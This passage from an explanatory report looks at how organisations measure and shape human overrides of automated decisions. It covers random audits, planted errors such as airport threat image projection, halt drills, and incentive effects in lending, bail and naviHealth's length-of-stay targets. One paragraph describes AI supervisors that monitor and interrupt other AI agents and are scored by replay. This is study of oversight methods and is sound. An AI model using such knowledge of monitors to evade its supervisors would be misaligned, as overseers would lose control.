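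A lender can also approve a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. If its officers make 148 high-side overrides a month and it reverses 5% of them, it will make about 89 such loans in a year. If 12 default, the true default rate is probably between 8% and 22%. That range is wide, but it suggests the officers are refusing people who are riskier than borrowers just above the cutoff, 6% of whom default. At £1,000 each, the defaults would cost £12,000, less whatever the lender earns on the other 77 loans.

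This kind of audit has ethical limits. A loan that someone cannot repay harms the borrower as well as the bank, so the lender should exclude applicants who are very likely to default from the audit. It would be wrong for a court to detain people at random for an audit. In medicine, PcMED Project's *Verification bias* notes that researchers may check a random sample of negative results when testing every patient would be impractical or unethical. Even then, an invasive test on someone who is probably healthy needs their consent and a good reason.

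Blind second review avoids these risks because it does not change what happens to anyone. A second reviewer judges each case without seeing the software's output or the first reviewer's decision. The sample should mix overrides with accepted decisions so that the reviewer cannot guess which is which. Reviewing all 248 of the lender's monthly overrides and as many accepted decisions would cost about £1,000 at £2 a review.

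Two reviewers can still make the same mistake, and some fields lack a definitive answer to check against. Pathologists writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* argued that early cancer diagnosis has no such answer, according to Health Imaging's *Machine learning’s success may depend on addressing 'gray areas' of cancer diagnosis*. A second opinion there can usefully show whether reviewers agree, but not whether the override was right.

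Organisations can sometimes learn part of what would have happened under the other decision by following up both the people whose decisions were overridden and those whose decisions stood. For example, a refused borrower may get a loan elsewhere and repay it. Slides from MPOG (2023), a hospital research network, describe a study of 246,265 emergency visits in which a model predicted who had a blocked heart artery. Doctors left 45% of the patients it rated most at risk untested, and 52% of those they did test had a blockage. The doctors may have had good reasons that were not in the data, so the researchers looked for later signs of missed heart attacks and for near-random variation in testing. Such follow-up is slow, and tracking people an organisation has turned away raises privacy questions.

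An organisation can also examine how staff responded to known software faults. The tool used by Allegheny County's child-welfare staff sometimes displayed the wrong risk score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff caught many of these errors and were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. Organisations can create such tests deliberately by planting errors, which the next section covers.

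The most direct method is randomised review, in which chance decides which cases a person reviews. The difference in results between the reviewed and unreviewed cases is the net effect of review, with good and bad overrides combined. But the method needs many cases. The lender's reviewer reduces wrong decisions from 200 to 148 in every 10,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the lender would need about 10,000 decisions in each group, and more if it could not identify every wrong one.

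Leaving half the cases unreviewed may also be illegal or unfair to the people in them. An organisation can instead randomise whether the reviewer sees the software's output, as in Dane County, or which cases get a second reviewer. This works only if the people affected don't know which group they are in, and if what a reviewer sees in one case doesn't change how that reviewer decides the next.

With software agents, researchers can sometimes run a task again to see what would have happened without the override. *ReplayRCA* (2026) used replays to score AI supervisors that could interrupt other AI agents, counting the damage they prevented minus a penalty for interruptions. In 149 cases, a supervisor watched a run that would have succeeded, and in 21 of these it raised a false alarm. The same approach could test human reviewers, but only on tasks that take place in a copy of the system, because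 real actions such as sending a payment can't be replayed.

An organisation should be careful about treating overrides as correct before checking them. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes using doctors' overrides to train clinical AI, but warns that the system may amplify a bias shared by the most heavily weighted doctors. If doctors keep rejecting a good recommendation, the system may stop making it, leaving no more overrides to examine. The paper therefore recommends comparing the system with clinical guidelines and monitoring the recommendations it no longer makes.

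### Judging by outcome alone

Even a fully observed outcome does not show whether a particular override was a good decision. Suppose a loan officer approves 20 applicants whom the system refused, each with a 5% chance of defaulting. These are good loans by the lender's standards, but there is a 64% chance that at least one will default. A manager who treats that default as proof of bad judgement will punish the officer for bad luck.

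A successful outcome can be misleading in the same way. In the earlier example of low-side loans to long-standing customers, 516 of the 600 borrowers repaid. An officer could cite any of those 516 loans as a success, even though 14% of the group defaulted, more than twice the rate for loans just above the cutoff.

Outcomes are also visible on only one side. If managers criticise officers for defaults but never find out about the good customers they turned away, the safest policy for an officer is to refuse every doubtful applicant. A judge faces the same pressure, since a crime by a released defendant may reach the newspapers and an unnecessary detention almost never does. (Following the software's recommendation can offer some cover from blame, which a later section discusses.)

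An organisation can assess an override more fairly by considering what the reviewer could have known at the time, and by using outcomes for groups of similar decisions. The lender could ask officers to write down the chance of default whenever they approve an applicant the system refused. If an officer writes 5% on 200 loans and about ten default, the estimates are sound, and none of the ten is evidence of a mistake. If 30 default, the officer is too optimistic about this kind of applicant and should change how they judge the next one.

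## How can planted errors test whether reviewers would intervene?

An organisation can estimate a reviewer's catch rate by planting known mistakes among real cases and counting how many the reviewer overrides. Because it made the mistakes, it knows the right answers and does not have to wait for an outcome such as a loan default. This avoids the problem of the unobserved alternative, but only for the errors that someone thought to plant.

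The lender could write 30 fictitious applications that its software appears to have refused by mistake, for example after misreading a payslip. Over a month, it would mix them into a reviewer's queue and log whether the reviewer overrides each refusal and how long each review takes. A reviewer who accepts a planted error within ten seconds probably never opened the payslip. One who accepts it after four minutes may have read the payslip without seeing what was wrong, in which case they need training more than extra time.

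### How many planted errors are enough?

If the reviewer catches 24 of the 30 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 90%. That is good evidence that the reviewer reads the files, but weak evidence of whether they are better than a colleague. A second reviewer who catches 27 would score 90%, but two equally good reviewers would differ by at least three catches more than a third of the time.

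The lender would need about 200 planted errors per reviewer to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 80% and 90%. Detecting one reviewer's decline from 80% to 70% would take about 290 planted errors before the decline and 290 after it. At 30 a month, each set would take almost ten months, which is too slow to be useful.

A team is easier to monitor than a single reviewer. Ten reviewers who each get 30 planted errors a month get 300 in total, so the lender could probably detect the same decline across the team from one month to the next. The errors have to be equally hard in both months, which the lender can arrange by drawing them at random from one pool.

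### Threat image projection

Airports have used this method the longest. Their version is called threat image projection, which Cormier and Fobes evaluated for the US Federal Aviation Administration in the 1990s. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the item was fictitious. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image, since the bag could also contain a real threat. If the item was not fictitious, staff inspect the bag further.

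EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate (the share of planted images they catch) falls below a threshold. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores, which a later section covers.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined whether the scores deserve this much weight. They had about 1.2 million responses to planted images from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners and not from luck. To do this, they split each screener's results into two random halves and checked how closely the halves agreed. Reliability rose with the number of images as a standard formula predicts:

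new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of the original test and k is how many times longer the new test is. On average, reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 125 images, 0.8 took 214 and 0.9 took 481. Testing experts recommend at least 0.7 for comparing groups and at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual. By the same formula, 30 images would give a reliability of about 0.36, so nearly two-thirds of the variation in screeners' scores would be due to chance.

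The scores also became less informative as the average hit rate rose above 90%, which left little room for screeners to differ. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 images in the first six months and 189 in the last six. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images, but the data could not distinguish between these explanations. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

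They then compared the planted-image scores with results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to get real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners found 79% of these items. A screener whose planted-image score was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. The scores therefore help identify better screeners, but they overestimate how well screeners in general detect real items, because hit rates were higher for planted images.

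Pooled scores can also reveal whether screeners detect less as a shift goes on. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which screeners' hit rate fell by 2% after ten minutes of heavy work and then declined faster as the shift continued. Pooling is needed because no single screener would see enough planted images in ten minutes to show this drop.

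Buser and colleagues' study provides good evidence about planted errors as a test of vigilance. It does not show how well the method measures overreliance on a computer's answer, because the screeners searched the bags without automated explosive detection.

### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) cites a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first drew wide attention to this effect in 2005 and have since tested it on professionals.

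Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the effect in a working hospital by planting 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without in the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer.

| | Normal work (about 1% cancer) | Laboratory (50% cancer) |
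|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists missed in normal work, so those seven were visible to a radiologist who expected to find cancer. The laboratory readers not only saw cancer more often but also knew they were in a study. Still, it is hard to see why radiologists would try less hard with patients who seemed real.

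Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much stronger evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion, in signal detection theory), but their ability to tell targets from other items (d′) did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in criterion, so the true average shift may be smaller than the published one. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, argue instead that people's attention drifts when there is little to find.

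### Planting errors changes their rarity

If reviewers miss errors because errors are rare, adding errors should make them miss fewer. The measured catch rate then describes reviewers who work with planted errors, and it may be higher than the rate without them. The distortion is greatest when the software is good:

| Real errors in 10,000 decisions | Error rate with no planting | With 30 planted | With 200 planted |
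|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| 30 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.3% | 2.0% |

The lender can plant 30 errors without much effect on how often its reviewer expects errors. If its software made only two errors a month, planting 30 would make errors 16 times as common, and planting the 200 needed to compare two reviewers properly would make them about 100 times as common.

This side effect is good for safety. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search screens of letters and symbols for rare targets. In one experiment, planting extra targets raised detection of the ordinary ones from 69% to 74% without increasing false alarms. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a similar result for airport screeners. They found more weapons in a set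 of bags that contained many of them, and they stayed sharper for the next set, where weapons were rare again.

The evidence for a benefit is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, though they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

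Feedback can help or hurt, depending on which cases it covers. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people the result after every case made them more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because nearly every message confirmed that no target was there. Feedback only on planted errors gives the impression that errors are common. The lender should therefore tell reviewers which planted errors they missed, but not congratulate them each time they accept a correct automated decision.

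An organisation can also measure how much planting errors distorts the catch rate by randomly assigning reviewers to groups with different planting rates. If one group catches 70% of errors at a low planting rate and another catches 85% at a high rate, reviewers would probably catch less than 70% with no planting. If the organisation stops planting errors after a good result, the catch rate will probably fall.

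### Errors that nobody thought to plant

Planted errors test reviewers on mistakes the organisation already knows about, and practice on those may not help with others. Becker and colleagues had people look for two targets, a T and an O. When every planted target was of one kind, people got better at finding that kind and no better at finding the other. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* similarly reports that players of an airport-security game spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who sees many planted payslip errors could therefore score well and still miss a new fault in how the software handles pensions.

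*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a conceptual paper about AI systems that write and test software, proposes dividing the share of the software's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of independently planted errors that the reviewer misses. A ratio of 1 means the two kinds of error are equally hard to catch. The lender's reviewer misses 50 of 200 real errors (25%) and 6 of 30 planted ones (20%), which gives a ratio of 1.25. With so few planted errors, the difference could easily be chance, but a ratio of 3 would mean that the planted errors were much too easy to catch. Planted errors cannot replace audits, because the lender still needs an audit to find the real errors the reviewer missed.

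Reviewers may also recognise a planted error as a test. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners judged about a third of the planted images unrealistic. They warn that screeners who only encounter planted threats may assume a bag is safe once they learn it contains no planted image. Ghanem recommends keeping the test cases secret and changing them regularly. The lender could also base new cases on errors recently found through audits or complaints.

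### Protecting applicants and scoring correct cases

If the lender planted an error by altering a real application, the applicant could lose a loan because a reviewer missed it. Fictitious applications avoid this risk. Evans and colleagues gave their mammograms invented names and identification numbers and kept the readings out of official records. They did not tell a radiologist that a case was planted until the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on it. The lender would need similar safeguards to keep fictitious applications away from credit agencies and out of the data that trains its next model. The EDPS accepts such tests only where they do not affect individuals.

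A test made up entirely of errors also cannot reveal wrong overrides. Evans and colleagues dealt with this by planting healthy cases too. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study had no usable figures for false alarms, partly because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized liquids. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) also studied a checked-baggage system that shows complete images prepared in advance. Such a system can include harmless bags and count how often screeners reject them.

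Planting correct cases works less well for measuring wrong overrides when they are rare. The lender's reviewer overrides 1% of correct decisions, so 30 planted correct cases would have a 74% chance of producing no wrong overrides. The lender could more efficiently estimate the catch rate from planted errors and the wrong-override rate from a blind second review of the month's 248 real overrides.

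### Drills for stopping the system

A planted error tests whether one reviewer notices one bad decision, but not whether the organisation can halt the whole system. That also depends on alarms, authority and a working switch, which a drill tests. Knight Capital's senior staff saw that something was wrong but had no procedure for halting the router. A drill would probably have revealed the missing procedure, but testing how well those staff spotted individual bad trades would not have.

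Ghanem recommends logging the time to halt in each drill and comparing it with the time available before serious harm. It helps to record separately how long staff take to notice the fault, decide to stop and halt the system. If they notice in one minute but then take 20 to find someone with permission to stop the system, better monitoring screens will not help much. At Knight's average loss of more than $10 million a minute, those 20 minutes would cost over $200 million.

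The drill should also check the state of the system after staff stop it. The lender could run the drill on a copy of its software, feed in a burst of wrong refusals, and confirm that pending applications are held rather than refused. Using a copy avoids delaying real applicants, but it cannot prove that the stop switch works on the live system, so the lender should occasionally test that switch too, at a quiet hour. Some drills should include a harmless surge in refusals to test whether staff stop the system needlessly.

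Drills are too infrequent to measure a success rate precisely. A stop that fails one time in four would still pass ten drills in a row about 6% of the time, and running ten drills at two a year would take five years. A single failed drill is more informative because it can expose a missing permission or a dead switch that the organisation can fix straight away.

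## How do workplaces already reward or punish overrides?

Reviewers often stand to gain or lose from an override, even where nobody has designed an incentive scheme. A manager may pay less to someone who overruled the software, and an override that goes badly may attract more blame than an error the reviewer let through. Both make it safer to accept the software's decision. Reviewers can also feel pressure to override, because someone who nearly always agrees with the software can look lazy or unnecessary. Researchers have found evidence of both pressures, and either can make decisions worse.

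### Lower bonuses for disagreeing with the AI

Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam ran a laboratory experiment on how managers treat people who depart from an AI's advice. According to their press release on ResponseSource, a decision-maker received a recommendation from a model and either followed it or made a different choice. A manager then set the decision-maker's bonus. Some managers could see all the recommendations, some only one and some none.

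Gaskell reports in *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions* that managers paid lower bonuses to people who departed from a recommendation, even when they knew something useful and got a better result. The penalty was especially likely when an override ended badly. As a result, decision-makers followed advice they had good reason to reject.

A hypothetical bonus scheme shows how this could affect the lender's loan officers. Suppose their manager pays them as follows for each decision:

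| | Decision turns out well | Decision turns out badly |
|---|---|---|
| Officer accepts | £100 | £60 |
| Officer overrides | £80 | £20 |

An officer who thinks the software is 70% likely to be wrong can expect £72 for accepting its decision and only £62 for overriding it. Overriding pays better only if the officer is more than 80% sure of an error. If the manager paid £100 for every good decision and £60 for every bad one, that threshold would be 50%. Requiring a written explanation only for overrides similarly discourages them, and raised the threshold to 75% in an earlier example.

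The manager's suspicion may be sensible, because the lender's software is right 98% of the time. Most overrides by a careless officer will therefore be mistakes, and one good result could be luck. But a manager who cuts the bonus for justified overrides as well teaches staff to keep useful knowledge to themselves. Kremer and colleagues want organisations to help managers assess the reasoning behind an override, which is fairer than judging it by the outcome.

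The press release overstates the results by claiming they show over-reliance on AI in many organisations, since the experiment took place in a laboratory. It also omits the size of the bonus cuts, so it is hard to say how much they would matter in a real job.

Bonuses can affect what people look at as well as what they decide. In an experiment by the economist Alex Chan, lending bonuses led people to skip explanations. A loan officer who hasn't read why a loan was refused is less likely to find a reason to override the refusal.

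### Sharing the blame

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that bail judges in Kentucky became much more lenient when an algorithm recommended leniency. The judges already had the algorithm's predictions of whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. From June 2011, they also received a recommendation not to demand money bail from anyone whose predicted risk was low or moderate. The risk calculation did not change, so the recommendation gave judges who already used the predictions no new information about the defendant.

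Lenient decisions rose by about 50% in low- and moderate-risk cases, compared with high-risk cases, where there was no such recommendation. Part of this increase may have come from the new policy's requirement that judges consider the predictions, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimated that judges had previously used them in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases just below the high-risk cutoff, although it should have had no effect if judges cared only about the predictions.

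As a further check, Albright looked at people who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors. A low-risk prediction would hardly have surprised a judge in these cases, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright argues that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the people who designed it, whereas a judge who ignored it cannot. This explanation fits the results, but Albright inferred it from the judges' decisions and did not measure blame. Judges may also have read the recommendation as what the state wanted them to do.

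Sharing blame does not necessarily make decisions worse. Fear of bad publicity already pushes judges towards detention, and a recommendation to release can offset that pressure. A recommendation to detain would probably add to it, by giving judges an excuse for the choice that is already safer for them.

Professional rules can create the same kind of protection. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), a theoretical paper by McLaughlin and Spiess, gives the example of a doctor whose treatment harms a patient. To avoid a malpractice suit, the doctor needs to show that the treatment followed accepted practice. A manager can also explain a bad hire more easily if the applicant did well on the pre-employment test. In both examples, the same mistake has worse consequences for the person if they made it against a recommendation.

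Teachers also seem to correct unfair marks less fully when they believe the marks came from an AI. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed Greek teachers identical student work with a deliberately inaccurate mark. The researchers randomly labelled the mark as a person's or an AI's, and separately varied whether it was too harsh or too lenient. They then measured how far the teachers' revised marks were from an objective mark.

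When the original score was too harsh, the remaining gap was 22% larger under the AI label. For example, if teachers left a student 10 marks short when they thought a person had graded the work, they would leave the same student about 12 marks short when they thought an AI had. The teachers may have expected less blame for leaving an AI's score in place, which would be an incentive, or they may have thought that an AI was more likely to be right, which would not. The 22% figure fits either explanation.

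### Looking too dependent on the AI

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) found the opposite pressure among 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. In July 2025, Almog hired them for a 30-minute job sorting images into categories. For each image, workers chose a category, saw an AI's recommendation and then made a final choice. The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would be invited back at double the rate, based partly on a human resources specialist's ratings.

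Almog randomly varied what the specialist would see about each worker. For one group, the specialist would see only the share of final answers that were correct. For another, the specialist would also see how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told all the workers that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be in another session of the same task with the same AI assistance, so they had no obvious reason to hide their use of the AI.

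| | Specialist sees accuracy only | Specialist also sees reliance on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers in the second group spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but these were no more accurate. They followed the AI less often but did not get better at choosing when to switch, and they made more mistakes.

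Both groups would have done better by copying the AI every time. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the AI was right on 85% of the images and that the workers knew this. Even workers whose reliance on the AI stayed private were about six percentage points less accurate than the AI, so concern about how others saw them explains only part of their reluctance.

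To find out what the workers were afraid of, Almog let them choose whether the public feedback on their Upwork profiles would describe their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. Some learned that the feedback would also show whether they had used the AI more or less than average, and they were more than twice as likely as the others to choose confidence. They apparently worried that switching often would make them look unsure of themselves.

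The fear had some basis. Almog later rehired workers and had them rate one another, with pay that depended on the accuracy of the person they were paired with. On average, they lowered someone's rating slightly more for three extra switches to the AI's answer than for one wrong answer. But the workers in the main experiment seem to have overreacted. The group whose reliance was visible lost roughly two correct answers for every three switches it avoided, so by this rough calculation, switching would have improved its ratings overall.

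Almog cites other evidence that people look down on colleagues who use AI. In one study, physicians thought that peers who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills. Such judgments matter most for people who still have to prove themselves. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models workers who make forecasts with help from an algorithm. Highly skilled workers have better information than the algorithm and should sometimes override it, while less skilled workers should always follow it. Because overriding can be a sign of skill, the less skilled also do it to protect their reputations, which makes their forecasts worse.

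### When each pressure is stronger

The strength of these pressures probably depends largely on what other people can see. In Almog's experiment, the specialist saw only totals for a whole session, so nobody could trace a mistake to a particular override. A bail judge's mistake can be traced to a particular case, and anyone who looks up the file can see what the recommendation was. Blame is therefore likely to be the stronger pressure where a single bad outcome is serious and easy to trace. Where managers see how often people agree with the software but rarely examine individual cases, people are likely to worry more about looking dependent.

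The hypothetical bonus scheme can include both. Suppose that every time an officer accepts the software's decision, the officer looks a little less capable, and values this loss at s pounds. Accepting is now worth 100 − 40r − s, where r is the officer's estimate of the probability that the software is wrong. Overriding is still worth 20 + 60r. The officer overrides when

r > (80 − s) ÷ 100

If s is zero, the threshold stays at 80%. If s is £30, it falls to 50%, which is what the lender would want if both kinds of mistake cost the same. If s is £50, it falls to 30%, and the officer overrides many decisions that are probably right.

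The two pressures might happen to cancel out at a lender, but they are unlikely to do so for every officer. Two officers' combined override rate could look normal even if one, who is new and on a temporary contract, has a high s and overrides too readily, while the other, who has 20 years' service, has nothing to prove and lets errors through.

One of Almog's results complicates this account. A third group of workers learned that the specialist had been told about their strong record on Upwork. If workers followed the AI less because they needed to prove their ability, this should have made them follow it more, but it did not. A good general record may be poor evidence of judgement on a particular task, or people may dislike appearing dependent on AI whatever others already think of them.

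The experiment also suggests that showing each officer's override rate to a lender's management may change the rate, because officers who seem to agree with the system too often will look for something to reverse. Managers would create less of this pressure if they looked only at accuracy, as the specialist did for Almog's first group. A lender would measure accuracy with planted errors and blind second reviews.

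### naviHealth's length-of-stay targets

Reporters have documented unusually direct pressure to follow an algorithm at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the US health insurer UnitedHealth. naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay, such as time in a nursing home, for Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide Medicare coverage. Its algorithm, nH Predict, predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

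Ross and Herman, reporters for the health news site STAT, describe the case of a patient named Walter. The algorithm estimated that she would need 16.6 days in a nursing home. A naviHealth medical director cited this figure when he or she asserted that Walter had recovered enough to no longer meet Medicare's coverage criteria. Two days later her insurer, Security Health Plan, refused to keep paying.

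An AI Incident Database article based on internal documents that STAT obtained reports that naviHealth told its case managers in 2022 to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the predicted length. In 2023 the company narrowed the target to 1%. Case managers who missed it faced discipline or dismissal. One told STAT that the company had fired her for missing the target and falling behind on paperwork.

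One per cent of 16.6 days is about four hours. The Online Journalism Awards entry for STAT's series *Denied by AI* describes the 1% figure as an overall target, so longer and shorter stays could offset one another. Even so, 100 patients with that prediction would have a combined allowance of about 17 extra days. One patient who needed to stay twice as long as predicted would use up all of it. To meet the target after a second such patient, the case manager would have to send other patients home early.

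A target like this penalises justified departures from the prediction as much as unjustified ones, as a maximum override rate does. It can also make the algorithm look more accurate than it is. If coverage ends on the predicted day, many patients will leave then, and the company will record a correct prediction whether or not they were ready. A 1% margin leaves case managers almost no room to act on information the algorithm lacks. Some limit on their discretion may still be reasonable, because they might otherwise approve very different stays for similar patients.

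UnitedHealth disputes that the algorithm makes decisions. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. In KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, a naviHealth spokesperson says the predictions help patients and nursing homes plan for discharge and "are estimates only". A prediction may well have no formal role in a decision, but it comes close to what the EDPS calls quasi-automation if staff can lose their jobs for departing from it.

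### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

The estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, writes that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs' *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used the 1% target to limit its employees' discretion and disciplined and dismissed those who deviated from the predictions.

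News stories about the case often say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter traces this figure to the complaint, which says that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If 10,000 patients are denied care, about 20 appeal and 18 win. Nobody has checked the other 9,980 denials, so on these figures alone the share of wrong denials could be almost anything. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the true rate lower than 90%, but very ill patients may be unable to appeal.

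In February 2025 the judge dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, the surviving claims focus on whether UnitedHealthcare followed its own policy documents, which state that clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions. The case may depend on whether those people exercised any judgement of their own. Records of how often they departed from the prediction, and of what happened to them when they did, would be useful evidence.

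In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealthcare to give the plaintiffs a wide range of documents about how it uses AI in claims, as ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* explains. In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). The court has not decided whether the allegations are true.

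### The moral crumple zone

The people closest to an automated system can take the blame for its failures even when they had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's analogy, the operator protects the system and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame for a failure. One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island, where it was easier to blame the operators than their training and instruments.

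Elish's claim that the operator takes most of the blame is compatible with Albright, who suggests that an algorithm takes some of the blame away from the person using it. Albright compares a judge who follows a recommendation with one who ignores it, while Elish compares the operator with the people who designed and chose the system. For example, a reviewer might get 70% of the blame for accepting a wrong decision, with the rest going to the software's designers, and 100% for a wrong override. The reviewer would take most of the blame either way but would still have a reason to accept the software's decision.

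Judges may also find it easier than most reviewers do to share blame. A judge can point to a published state policy and has the standing to be heard. A case manager who signs a refusal may be able to point only to an internal target that the public has never seen and the employer may describe as guidance.

Punishing the reviewer equally for both kinds of mistake would remove the incentive to accept the automated decision, but it would be unfair if the reviewer could not have noticed the error. It would also let the organisation avoid responsibility for its own choices. If naviHealth's case managers took the blame for patients who went home too soon, the executives who set the 1% target would have less reason to change it.

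## Do bonuses for independent judgement produce better overrides?

If staff accept automated decisions they believe are wrong because overriding takes effort or they fear blame, an employer could pay them to use their own judgement. Experiments show that such bonuses can sharply change how often people accept an AI system's answer. It is much less certain that they improve decisions, partly because an employer can pay only for what it can measure.

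### Paying for one part of a job

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that a bonus for one task can draw effort away from others. In one of their examples, teachers who are paid according to test scores may spend more time on the basic skills that the tests cover and less on creative thinking, which the tests miss. Similarly, a factory that pays workers for each item may get more items of lower quality.

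In the simplest version of their model, a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one it cannot. An hour on either is equally tiring. On a fixed wage, the worker is content to do a certain amount of work and to split it as the employer asks. A bonus for the measured task makes an hour on it worth more to the worker than an hour on the unmeasured task, so the worker drops the unmeasured task. If the job is worthless without that task, the employer does best by offering no bonus, even if it can measure the other task well.

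Real workers rarely go that far, and the model allows for milder cases. If doing one task makes the other easier, a bonus for the first can help both. For example, a bonus that led loan officers to read files more carefully would make them more likely to catch errors and less likely to reverse correct decisions. But an officer can override a decision without reading the file, so a bonus for overrides may not have this effect.

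### Four ways to pay the lender's reviewer

Reviewer A cuts the lender's wrong decisions from 200 to 148 a month by overriding whenever the evidence suggests at least a 20% chance of an error. A threshold of 50% would suit the lender better. The table shows how four bonus schemes, one of them in two versions, could change the result if A's ability to recognise errors stays the same.

| What the lender pays for | When A overrides | Overrides | Wrong decisions after review |
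|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | Chance of error above 20% | 248 | 148 |
| Every override (£20) | Chance of error above 2% | 842 | 668 |
| An override rate between 2% and 3% | 200 cases at random | 200 | 392 |
| Every override later upheld (£20) | Chance of error above 10% | 356 | 226 |
| The same, minus £20 for each override not upheld | Chance of error above 55% | 131 | 110 |
| Every correct independent decision (£1) | Never | 0 | 200 |

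If the lender paid for every override, A would earn the most by reversing all 10,000 decisions. The lender would not allow that for long, so the table shows the case where A only becomes much more suspicious. A then catches 187 errors but reverses 655 correct decisions.

A target band for the override rate limits this damage, but A can meet the target by reversing any 200 decisions without opening a file. The band can also leave errors uncorrected when the software fails. If a faulty update raises the number of errors to 1,000, a reviewer who stops at 300 overrides to stay within the band will leave at least 700 of them in place.

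The lender could pay only for overrides that a second reviewer upholds after a blind check. A would then lose only the effort of making an override that was rejected. If A values that effort at £2, a £20 bonus makes an override worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 10%. The lender would end up with 226 wrong decisions, more than the 200 it would have with no review. Deducting £20 for each rejected override raises the threshold to 55% and cuts the number of wrong decisions to about 110.

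Even with the deduction, this scheme discourages reviewers from stopping the process. Suppose a faulty update will wrongly refuse 2,010 applicants unless someone intervenes. A would earn £200 by reversing ten refusals and then stopping the process, but £40,200 by letting it run and reversing all 2,010. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. The lender could therefore pay someone a fixed wage to watch for patterns of error.

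Paying for correct independent decisions does not favour disagreement over agreement. But if A can see the software's answer, A can copy it and claim to have decided independently. At £1 per correct decision, A would earn £9,800 a month without catching any errors.

### Why people accept answers they could improve on

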